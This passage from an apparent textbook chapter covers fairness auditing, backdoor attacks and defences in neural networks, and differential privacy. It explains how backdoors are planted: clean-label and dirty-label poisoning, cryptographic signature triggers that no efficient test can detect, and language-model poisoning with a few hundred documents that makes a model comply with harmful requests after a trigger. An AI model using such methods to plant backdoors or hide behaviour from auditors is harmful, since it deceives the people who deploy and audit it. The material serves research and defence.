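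*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) splits each group's error into label noise, error from a model that is too simple, and error from training on one particular sample. In large image networks trained on a fixed dataset, the first two are close to zero, so the fairness gap on new images comes almost entirely from the third, which can't be seen in the training images. In the paper's tests on photographs of celebrities, existing methods narrowed the gap by lowering accuracy in every group, most of all in the group that started highest. Equalized odds permits this, since a network that guesses at random satisfies it.

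*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) tested several methods on CheXpert, the public X-ray collection. The table gives the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over five diagnoses.

| Training | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Penalty for unequal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
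| Equalized odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Equalized odds penalty on validation images | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Minimizing the worse group's loss | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

In the X-ray results, the equalized odds penalty lowered accuracy without improving fairness. On the validation set of about 45,000 images, the penalty on the training images lowered the average AUC from 0.753 to about 0.74 and left the gap at 0.007. The penalty nearly doubled the gap on the test set, but this is weak evidence that it made the network less fair, because the test set has only 234 images and a change of 0.04 could be chance.

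The team's face recognition experiment gives stronger evidence. Their network recognized women less accurately than men, so they trained it to separate women's faces more widely from one another. On new photographs of people it had seen in training, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points. On photographs of 1,000 people it had never seen, the gap rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points, as accuracy fell from 90.7% to 85.7% for women and from 94.9% to 93.8% for men.

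Improving fairness for one sensitive attribute can also hide harm on another, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering. The penalty for unequal loss seemed to narrow the gap between men and women on the X-ray test set, but differences between age groups grew. The test set is small and its age groups are tiny, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

These failures come mainly from the training method and the limited data, and do not show that a fair and accurate network is impossible. One alternative is to set a threshold for each group, as Rodolfa and colleagues did. One number per group is much harder to overfit than millions of weights, but thresholds can't make the network better at recognizing illness in the harder group. Zietlow and colleagues instead generated extra training images for the group with the lowest accuracy on held-out data. Of the methods they tested, this was the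 only one that improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group.

Newer methods report better results. *FairNet* (2025) uses a detector to find inputs on which the network is likely to be biased and applies a correction only to those. The equalized odds gap was 5.8 points when the sensitive attribute was known for every example and 7.1 points when it was known for only 0.1% of them. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) found that many penalties achieve demographic parity at low accuracy but fail to maintain it as accuracy rises. Its proposed penalty kept the demographic parity gap smaller at most accuracy levels, but the gap still grew with accuracy.

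### What can be certified

When an auditor certifies group fairness from a random sample, the margin of error depends on the size of the smallest group. To estimate a true positive rate of about 80% to within five points, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 250 ill patients from that group. If the group makes up 2% of a hospital's patients and a tenth of them are ill, finding that many requires records from about 125,000 patients. Groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as women over 80 from one ethnic group, are smaller still.

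Small groups also make comparisons unstable. In Tomar's study, the combinations of race and sex had a median of 161 people in the test data. When he reran ordinary training with a different random seed, which also changed the sample, the worst-off combination changed about 58% of the time. Rodolfa and colleagues had a similar problem when they chose a separate model for each group. The method equalized detection rates poorly for Hispanic people, who made up 11% of the population, but became competitive when they resampled the data to raise that share above 20%.

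Missing sensitive attributes make the uncertainty worse. Suppose a group has 100 ill patients, but the hospital recorded group membership for only 60 of them, and the network caught 48 of those 60. The measured true positive rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on how many of the other 40 the network caught. A larger sample doesn't narrow this range if the same share of records is missing. Tomar tested a less severe problem by hiding attributes from the training methods but not from the auditor. Hiding only some of the attributes changed the audit's recommended method less often than rerunning the audit did. When all of them were hidden, the methods that needed them produced the same model as ordinary training.

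For individual fairness, tools similar to robustness verifiers, such as Fairify, try to prove that changing only a person's sensitive attribute never changes a network's answer. This works for tables with a separate entry for sex or race, but not for X-rays, which have no such entry to change. Even in tables, other entries may reveal the same information, so a network that ignores the attribute can still treat the groups unequally. The full definition of individual fairness covers every pair of similar people. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that no method based on samples can guarantee fairness for all pairs, and proposes a weaker version that samples can support.

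A change in the population can violate some fairness definitions while others still hold. Suppose illness in group B rises from 30% to 50%, while ill and healthy patients each look the same as before. The network in the equalized odds table keeps its true and false positive rates, so equalized odds still holds. But it now flags 45% of group B instead of 31%, and the share of flagged patients who are ill rises from 77% to 89%. A network that satisfied demographic parity or calibration before such a change would generally violate it afterwards. Equalized odds can also fail if one group's cases become milder, as in the pneumonia example. Rodolfa and colleagues found that their thresholds still reduced disparities in later cohorts, so a fairness correction can keep working after some changes, but only a new audit can show whether it has.

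## Showing that a network has no backdoor, and the cost of removing one

An auditor with enough patient records can measure unequal error rates, because the records include the affected patients. Backdoors are much harder to find by testing on ordinary inputs, which almost never contain the attacker's trigger.

### How attackers plant backdoors

An attacker who can alter only the training data relies on the developer's training to plant the backdoor. Stamping X-rays and relabelling them "healthy", as in the earlier example, is a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct, and the attacker might add a faint pattern only to X-rays of healthy patients. A doctor who rechecks the labels finds nothing wrong, but the network can learn to associate the pattern with "healthy".

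A dishonest trainer has more power, because the trainer controls the weights as well. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor so that a tiny change to an application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. It could then sell these changes to applicants.

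Clean accuracy reveals neither kind of attack. If one ordinary input in a million happens to contain the trigger, a test on 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including one, and a single extra error would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

### What counts as a backdoor

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, apply the usual threshold on attack success to stamps, small patches of pixels that replace part of an image. A network g has no backdoor for class t at threshold s if

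Pr[ g(x with the stamp) = t ] < s for every stamp of a given size and every position

where x is a random test image. Since the defender doesn't know the trigger, the definition has to cover every possible one, and it works only if somebody limits what a trigger may be. A stamp as large as the image would replace it entirely, so every network would have a backdoor for every class it ever predicts.

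Some natural features also meet the definition. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet's training set without changing any labels. Networks trained on these images then tended to label other pictures "cat" when a hat was added. Even when the training set is unmodified, adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make a network answer "tennis ball". The paper also cites earlier work in which networks became more likely to answer "deer" when antlers were added to CIFAR-10 images of other classes.

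The hat and the tennis ball differ in the attacker's intention, which can't be seen in the images. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no method can recognise planted triggers in general without assumptions about the data or the attack.

Removing a natural trigger can in principle reduce accuracy. Antlers, for example, are good evidence of a deer, so a network that ignored them would probably misclassify some real deer. Removing a planted trigger need not reduce accuracy, because a network trained on the same examples without the tampering would lack the backdoor and lose no accuracy. When accuracy does fall, it is because the defender doesn't know what to remove.

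Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength as the average change in models' output on other examples with that feature when the training set contains n + 1 such examples instead of n. In one demonstration, they put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their method estimates strength with an approximation that needs less computation, then removes the examples that contain the strongest feature. It worked against a range of standard attacks. But a rare dog breed can also be a strong feature, since accuracy on that breed improves quickly with each added photograph, so the method could remove useful examples from data nobody has tampered with.

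### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some backdoors are undetectable to two kinds of observer. Both can run any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

The black-box observer can submit inputs and see the answers but cannot inspect the network. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They make digital signatures possible. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. A dishonest trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary network. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as its signature. If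 the signature is valid, the network gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves as before. An observer would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help the observer find new ones, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

Someone who reads the network's code might notice the signature check. The second theorem therefore covers a white-box observer, who sees the architecture, all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer:

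g(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(aᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the vectors aᵢ from a Gaussian distribution and fits only the weights wᵢ to the data. A dishonest trainer draws the aᵢ from a distribution that looks Gaussian but depends on a secret vector k, so that aᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half for every i. Adding k to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a period and reverses its sign, which reverses the answer. Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so a customer who checks every other step still cannot rule out the backdoor.

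The paper gives a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, under a different assumption. In both cases the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights. Modern training adjusts all the layers, and the theorem does not show that a white-box backdoor would survive that training, let alone remain undetectable.

The result also limits robustness certificates. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust networks, and a dishonest trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in it. Every input to the backdoored network would have a harmful version nearby, yet no efficient test could tell the network from a robust one. A customer therefore can't expect an efficient test that passes every robust network and fails all others. Certificates built into the architecture are less exposed. Checking a Lipschitz certificate is itself an efficient test, and a network with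 a harmful change inside the certified radius would fail it. The attacker would have to use larger changes, which is still possible because current radii are so small.

Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any network, with one extra layer and a similar number of weights, so that it computes the same function but has a zero gradient for every loss. Gradient descent then changes no weights, so the backdoor stays intact, though a careful customer could notice that training has no effect.

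### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods remove backdoors without detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The methods build on older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo some large number, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, a user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

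The same idea works for a model that is right on nearly all ordinary inputs, provided the true labels have a simple structure. If the labels are close to a linear function, the defender picks two random inputs on a straight line with the suspicious one. Each is distributed like an ordinary input, so the attacker probably hasn't corrupted the model's answers there. The defender fits a line through those two answers to estimate the suspicious input's label, repeats this several times and takes the median estimate.

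This method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input features. But the method magnifies small errors. With 1,000 features, the basic version guarantees a prediction within 1 unit only if the supplied model is within 0.00005 units on nearly all inputs. An improved version, which assumes that the noise in the true labels is harmless, magnifies errors by a factor of order d^0.9 instead of order d, where d is the number of features.

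For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, the defender can build a new model. The defender uses the supplied model only to identify which combinations of features matter, then estimates their weights from clean data. The attacker has almost no influence on the new model.

Neither method requires the defender to trust the supplied model. The defender can check its accuracy with a small random sample, so the only security assumption is about the true labels. That assumption is strong, and nobody has shown that the labels of photographs or X-rays are close to linear functions or shallow trees. The theorems show that a backdoor can be removed without first being detected, but they don't provide a way to clean an image classifier until someone finds a similar structure in image data. A defender with enough clean data can train a new network, so removal is useful only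 when it takes less data or computation than retraining.

Randomized smoothing is a weak substitute, because its noisy copies all lie close to the input and an attacker can corrupt the network's answers throughout that region. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that smoothing neutralises backdoors that rely on changes to the input much smaller than the noise. But a trainer who knows the noise level can prepare a backdoor that needs a larger change.

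### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to examine every possible trigger, since it could be enough to recognise one when somebody uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a function, and chance picks the trigger input. The attacker then changes the function's answer at the trigger and on at most a small share c of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to tell which. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could hide the backdoor too easily.

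One defence is to train many new models on small samples of the suspect function's outputs. Each sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs where the backdoor changed the output, so the new models tend to predict the original output at the trigger. If most of their predictions for an input differ from the suspect function's output, the defender rejects that input.

With unlimited computing time, the best possible defence gives a wrong verdict with probability proportional to V × c, up to the 50% of pure guessing. Here c is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, and V is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class of functions can label in every possible way. If a network architecture can fit every labelling of some set of a million images, V is at least a million, and the defence is reliable only when the backdoor affects far fewer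 than one input in a million. Real triggers may well be that rare among ordinary inputs.

Computing time is the harder limit. An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that none exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs that behave identically. In the proof, the attacker changes one output of a pseudorandom function and then scrambles the program, so no efficient defence can tell which output changed.

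Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for all networks. The theorem leaves open whether one can work for the networks that ordinary training produces. Defence can also be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees with uniformly random inputs. There the defender only has to count the tests the tree applies to an input. A change that affects few inputs has to sit at the end of a long branch, so the defender rejects any input that reaches the end of a long branch.

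### Proving that no small stamp works

Exact guarantees are possible if the defender sufficiently limits which triggers to consider. Pham and Sun consider 3-by-3-pixel stamps on MNIST digits. Such a stamp fits in 676 positions, with more than 10²¹ possible patterns in each. For every position, their verifier lets the nine pixels take any value and computes a region that contains all possible outputs, much as robustness verifiers do. It then checks whether one stamp could make the network assign a whole group of images to the target class.

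Sampling extends the result from a few images to a success rate. A stamp that works on at least 90% of images works on all five images in a random group at least 59% of the time (0.9⁵). So if the verifier rules out a shared stamp for clearly more than 41% of such groups, probably no stamp reaches 90%. For one small network and target class 0, this conclusion required 95 groups.

In their main test, they used 100 test images to try to verify 51 networks trained on clean data for each of ten target classes, and succeeded in 455 of 510 cases. Each success shows only that no stamp works on all 100 images, so a stamp that works on 99 could still exist. They tested the stronger claim about success rates on six networks with 10 or 50 units per layer. At the 90% threshold, using groups of five, they verified three networks for all ten classes and a fourth for nine. One of these four took nearly six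 hours, and another network reached the ten-hour limit.

Verification leaves the network unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. But it doesn't rule out larger stamps, faint patterns over the whole image, or most triggers that differ from one image to the next. It also finds triggers that nobody planted. At a threshold of 80%, Pham and Sun found working stamps for two classes in a network trained on clean data. By the definition, this network has two backdoors, but they are probably just weaknesses that a single change can exploit on many images.

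### Voting over separate parts of the data

A developer who controls training can limit how much any one training example affects the result. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each, and lets the networks vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and so at most one vote.

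Suppose 150 of 250 networks vote "cat" and 80 vote "dog". Each insertion can turn at most one cat vote into a dog vote, which reduces the lead of 70 by two. "Cat" therefore still leads after 34 insertions, whatever the attacker inserted. Altering an existing example counts as a removal and an insertion, so "cat" also still leads after 17 alterations.

The certificate also covers backdoors, even though the attacker changes the test image as well as the training data. It guarantees that the poisoned networks classify an image containing the trigger as networks trained on clean data would. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this helps only if the trigger, such as a tennis ball, would not mislead networks trained on clean data.

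Levine and Feizi certify that the predictions for at least half of the test images withstand more than 500 inserted training images on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10. Nine images are less than 0.02% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, while experiments on backdoor attacks usually poison 1% or 5% of the data.

The method loses accuracy because each network sees so few examples. Withstanding 500 insertions requires a lead of at least 1,000 votes, and therefore more than 1,000 networks, each trained on fewer than 60 of MNIST's 60,000 images. Protecting against changed labels loses less accuracy, because every network can still learn from all the images and only the labels have to be divided. That version withstands more than 600 changed labels for at least half of the MNIST test images and keeps over 93% clean accuracy. Ordinary networks score about 99%, so even on this easy task the loss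 is around six points. Khaddaj and colleagues add that many features important for accuracy appear in only a few examples, so a network trained on a small part of the data may never see them.

The loss therefore comes from finite data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by reusing each example in several networks according to a fixed plan. Much larger gains may require networks that learn from fewer examples. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner already comes within a constant factor of the best protection any method could offer.

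### Filtering, reconstruction, pruning and fine-tuning

Most defences in use come without a proof. Each relies on an assumption about how backdoors look or behave, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

Data filtering removes suspicious examples from the training set. Spectral Signatures, one of the earliest such methods, trains a network, compares its internal features for examples of the same class and discards the outliers. It works if poisoned examples produce unusual features. Khaddaj and colleagues cite attacks that avoid detection by making the features of poisoned and clean examples similar.

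Trigger reconstruction searches for a pattern that makes a trained network assign many images to one class. In Pham and Sun's version, an image adds nothing to the loss if the target class already has the highest score. Otherwise, it adds the gap between the highest score and the target's score. The defender adjusts the pattern's pixels to reduce the total loss over all images. Neural Cleanse, a widely used method, runs a similar search for every class and flags the network if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others. The size comparison fails when the trigger is large but natural-looking, such as a hat.

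Pruning deletes units that are rarely active on clean images, since the backdoor may depend on them. It can lower accuracy if the network needs the same units for rare but legitimate inputs, and it fails if the backdoor uses units that ordinary images also activate. Fine-tuning continues training on clean examples to try to move the weights away from the backdoor. But a backdoored network already does well on clean examples, so the loss is low and further training may do little to change the parts of the network that respond to the trigger. Many defences therefore combine fine-tuning with pruning or with a reconstructed trigger.

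### Accuracy lost against attack success removed

*SoK*, the November 2025 review of 183 defence papers, also ran more than 3,000 experiments on about 15 defences. The table shows some of its CIFAR-100 results, averaged over several attacks and architectures. The attackers poisoned 5% of the training data for every column except the one for clean accuracy without an attack.

| Defence | What it does | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned | Attack success, 5% poisoned |
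|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | flags suspicious inputs during use | 82.4% | 82.2% | 87.9% |
| Spectral Signatures | filters training data | 69.1% | 55.0% | 79.6% |
| PDB | plants a protective backdoor of the developer's own | 71.6% | 62.2% | 22.0% |
| NAD | fine-tunes with a second network as teacher | 68.3% | 61.8% | 20.5% |
| Trap and Replace | confines the backdoor to a part that it then replaces | 55.3% | 53.3% | 17.9% |
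| I-BAU | trains the network to ignore reconstructed triggers | 39.6% | 38.6% | 25.9% |
| Meta-Sift | selects training data that seem clean | 12.6% | 12.2% | 47.5% |

BadExpert preserved clean accuracy but did little to stop the attacks, so its results roughly approximate those of an undefended network. NAD cut attack success by about 67 points compared with BadExpert, but it also cut clean accuracy by about 20. Even when there was no attack, NAD's clean accuracy was about 14 points lower than BadExpert's, so a developer with clean data would lose much of this accuracy without having a backdoor to remove.

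Results vary widely between triggers, which the averages don't show. PDB and NAD reduced attack success to 1% or less on CIFAR-100 when the trigger was a visible or blended-in pattern, and they kept clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. They did not stop Narcissus, a clean-label attack. Trap and Replace limited its success rate to about 22% with 53% clean accuracy, and the methods that lowered the rate more also reduced clean accuracy to below 10%.

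The ranking also changes with the dataset. On MNIST, PDB kept about 99% clean accuracy with attack success below 10%. On ImageNet, NAD and I-BAU destroyed the network's accuracy. Meta-Sift, which had the second-lowest clean accuracy of the defences on CIFAR-100, kept about 71% on ImageNet and held attack success below 1%. The reviewers used each method's default settings and say that tuning might have improved several of them. Much of the lost accuracy therefore probably comes from the methods and their settings.

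Published results often don't show how much a defence reduces accuracy. According to *SoK*, only about 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences report clean accuracy. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth on ImageNet.

Many papers also leave out adaptive attackers, who design their attacks around the defence. About 58% of papers consider them (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). In the rest, a low attack success rate shows only that the defence stops attackers who don't know about it. The measured rate can also be unreliable. When the reviewers repeated one experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences, although clean accuracy was stable for most.

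### Poisoned language models

Developers train language models on text from the public web, which attackers can edit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is nearly the same for small and large models. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, they used poisoned documents that contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens (word fragments).

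The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected attack success for a given number of poisoned ones. The poisoned models scored about as well on standard language benchmarks as models fine-tuned without poison, so clean performance again did not reveal the backdoor.

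Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and backdoors that trigger more complex behaviour may need more poisoned documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors learned from web text survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

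Clean data can also strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. The answers contained only numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these sequences, never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 sequences written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German. Training longer on the 5,000 poisoned sequences alone did not produce this effect.

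The researchers explain it with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so training can associate German with either. It favours the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the effect disappears in ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the task without any influence from the German instruction, which leaves the name as the better explanation. With P poisoned and C clean examples, the share of the behaviour that the model learns to show for the trigger is

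1 / (1 + b/P + b/(a + qC))

where q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, and a and b are constants. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and b = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 clean ones raises this to 76%. Once clean data are plentiful, the last term almost vanishes and only the number of poisoned examples matters. This fits the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found, although their attack and models were different.

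Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in a small MNIST image classifier, which they fine-tuned on 500 digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch and the label 7. The patch made the network label only 9.8% of other digits as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones to have this effect.

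The language experiments used small models and deliberately constructed data, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. They do expose a weakness in data filtering, because a developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone may find nothing, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with similar clean data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify where each example came from, such as special templates or tags, before mixing data from several sources, but have not tested this.

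## Privacy in training and why it costs accuracy

A backdoor shows how strongly a few training examples can affect a network. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record. But networks also learn useful things from single records, so this limit can reduce accuracy.

### Memorization and membership inference

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorization by comparing training with and without one example:

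mem(i) = Pr[ g(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training with example i ] − Pr[ g(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training without it ]

The probabilities come from the random choices made in training. Suppose a hospital trains 100 networks on all its X-rays and another 100 on all of them except one unusual X-ray. If 95 networks in the first group give that X-ray's recorded diagnosis but only 20 in the second group do, the score is 0.75. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5. The average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. That gives an average of roughly 0.11 for Gabriel and Yusuf's X-ray network.

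Membership inference exploits the same difference. An attacker who has a patient's X-ray can train comparison networks on similar data, half of them with that X-ray and half without. The attacker then checks which half is closer to the hospital's network in confidence about the X-ray. For a typical image, both halves are about equally confident, so the attacker can only guess. For an unusual image, the two halves can differ a lot, which may be why a few patients in the study by Knolle and colleagues were so easy to identify.

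### What ε and δ mean

A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained networks,

Pr[ M(X) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(X′) ∈ S ] + δ

The inequality must hold in both directions, so one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from the small allowance δ. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, give the usual rule that δ should be far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. A procedure that published one randomly chosen patient's full file would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n.

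The table shows what each value of ε allows when δ is small enough to ignore. The third column is for an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a patient is in the training data. The last column gives the largest share of members that any attack could identify while misidentifying 1% of non-members as members.

| ε | Largest probability ratio | Attacker's certainty, at most | Members identified, at most |
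|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88.1% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The guarantee at ε = 1 protects every patient, whatever the attacker knows, but at ε = 8 it rules out almost nothing by itself. Real attacks usually achieve much less than these limits allow, because the definition has to cover an attacker who knows every other record. A network trained at ε = 8 may therefore still resist every known attack, but the evidence for its privacy then comes from testing rather than from the proof.

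Two further properties make the definition practical. No later use or modification of the trained network can weaken the guarantee unless it draws on the training data again. The privacy budgets of successive computations on the same data add up, so a developer can build a long private procedure out of short ones.

### DP-SGD step by step

DP-SGD changes the ordinary training step in four ways.

1. **Sample.** The developer includes each record in the batch independently, with a small probability q.
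2. **Clip.** The developer computes a separate gradient for each record and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. **Add noise.** The developer adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by the expected batch size B.
4. **Account.** A program called a privacy accountant works out the budget spent so far, and training stops before it exceeds the target.

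The noisy gradient that replaces the ordinary one is therefore

(1/B) · [ Σ clip(∇L(θ; xⱼ, yⱼ), C) + noise ]

Clipping limits how far one record can move the sum of the gradients, and the noise hides a movement of that size. Clipping and noise reduce accuracy in different ways. For example, a network with two weights trains on a batch of four X-rays. Three are typical, and each has the gradient (0.6, 0). The fourth shows a rare disease and has the gradient (0, 6). With C = 1 and σ = 1, the average gradient changes as follows.

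| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| After clipping | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| After noise (one standard deviation either way) | 0.20 to 0.70 | 0.00 to 0.50 |

Clipping cuts the rare X-ray's contribution to a sixth of its original size, so the network now learns mostly from the typical cases. The noise is drawn the same way for both weights, but it gives weight 2 a 16% chance of moving in the wrong direction. With 4,000 X-rays in the same proportions, the noise in each weight would shrink to 0.00025, but the clipped average would be just as distorted. Raising C to 6 would remove the distortion but make the noise six times as large.

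Noise reduces accuracy more in large networks because each weight receives its own noise. With 4,000 X-rays and ten million weights, the noise in any one weight is tiny, but its total length is about 0.79, more than the clipped average's length of 0.51.

Sampling lowers the privacy budget of each training step, because a record that isn't in the batch leaks nothing at that step. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting budget as ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), where q is the sampling rate and ε is the step's budget for the records in its batch. With ε = 1 and q = 0.005, the step's budget for the whole dataset is only 0.0086. Adding up 20,000 such steps still gives 171, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Privacy accounting methods give much smaller provable totals by tracking how the privacy loss varies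 from step to step instead of assuming the worst case every time.

Most developers shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches, which is faster than sampling each record independently, but report the privacy budget for independent sampling. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) cites earlier work showing that shuffling has weaker provable privacy, so some networks have a larger ε than their developers state.

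### Why accurate learning can require memorization

Feldman argues that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable however the network is trained. His model treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. Some therefore appear exactly once in the training data, and if the network can't infer the label of that one example from the others, it has to memorize that label.

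Suppose a hospital has 10,000 X-rays, and 80% of its patients have kinds of illness that appear in many of the X-rays. The two groups of illnesses in this table each account for another 10% of patients.

| Group | Number of kinds | Frequency of each kind | Kinds with exactly one X-ray | Share of future patients with those kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 368 | 3.7% |
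| Very rare | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 990 | 0.1% |

The network trains on about 1,358 X-rays that resemble no others. If it memorizes them all, it can correctly diagnose another 3.8% of future patients. If it memorizes none and guesses between two diagnoses, it gets half of those patients wrong and loses 1.9 points of accuracy. Nearly all the benefit comes from the uncommon kinds, but nothing in a single X-ray distinguishes these from kinds that will hardly ever recur. To get the benefit, the network therefore also has to memorize the records of 990 patients with those rarer illnesses.

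Feldman proves in general that a learner's error exceeds the best achievable error by at least τ₁ for each singleton it gets wrong, where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a singleton's subpopulation. In the hospital example, τ₁ is about 0.000028. For a standard long-tailed distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and a learner that doesn't fit them loses about seven percentage points of accuracy.

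How much of this loss is unavoidable under differential privacy depends on ε. In the hospital example, a network that hasn't trained on a singleton gets it right half the time. With ε = 1, training on the singleton can raise that to at most 82%, so the hospital must lose at least 0.7 points of accuracy. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.98% and the unavoidable loss is almost zero. The long-tail argument therefore explains some of the loss at small ε but very little of it at ε = 8, where many of the published measurements lie.

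More data also reduces the accuracy loss. With 100,000 X-rays, nearly every uncommon kind appears several times, and a network that memorizes no singletons loses about 0.45 points instead of 1.9. This loss comes from having finite data, although in a distribution with a longer tail, new singletons keep appearing as the dataset grows.

### Testing the premises

The theorem applies to real data only if enough of the distribution lies in subpopulations with a frequency near 1/n, a singleton's label cannot be inferred from the other examples, and memorizing one example helps the model label others from the same subpopulation.

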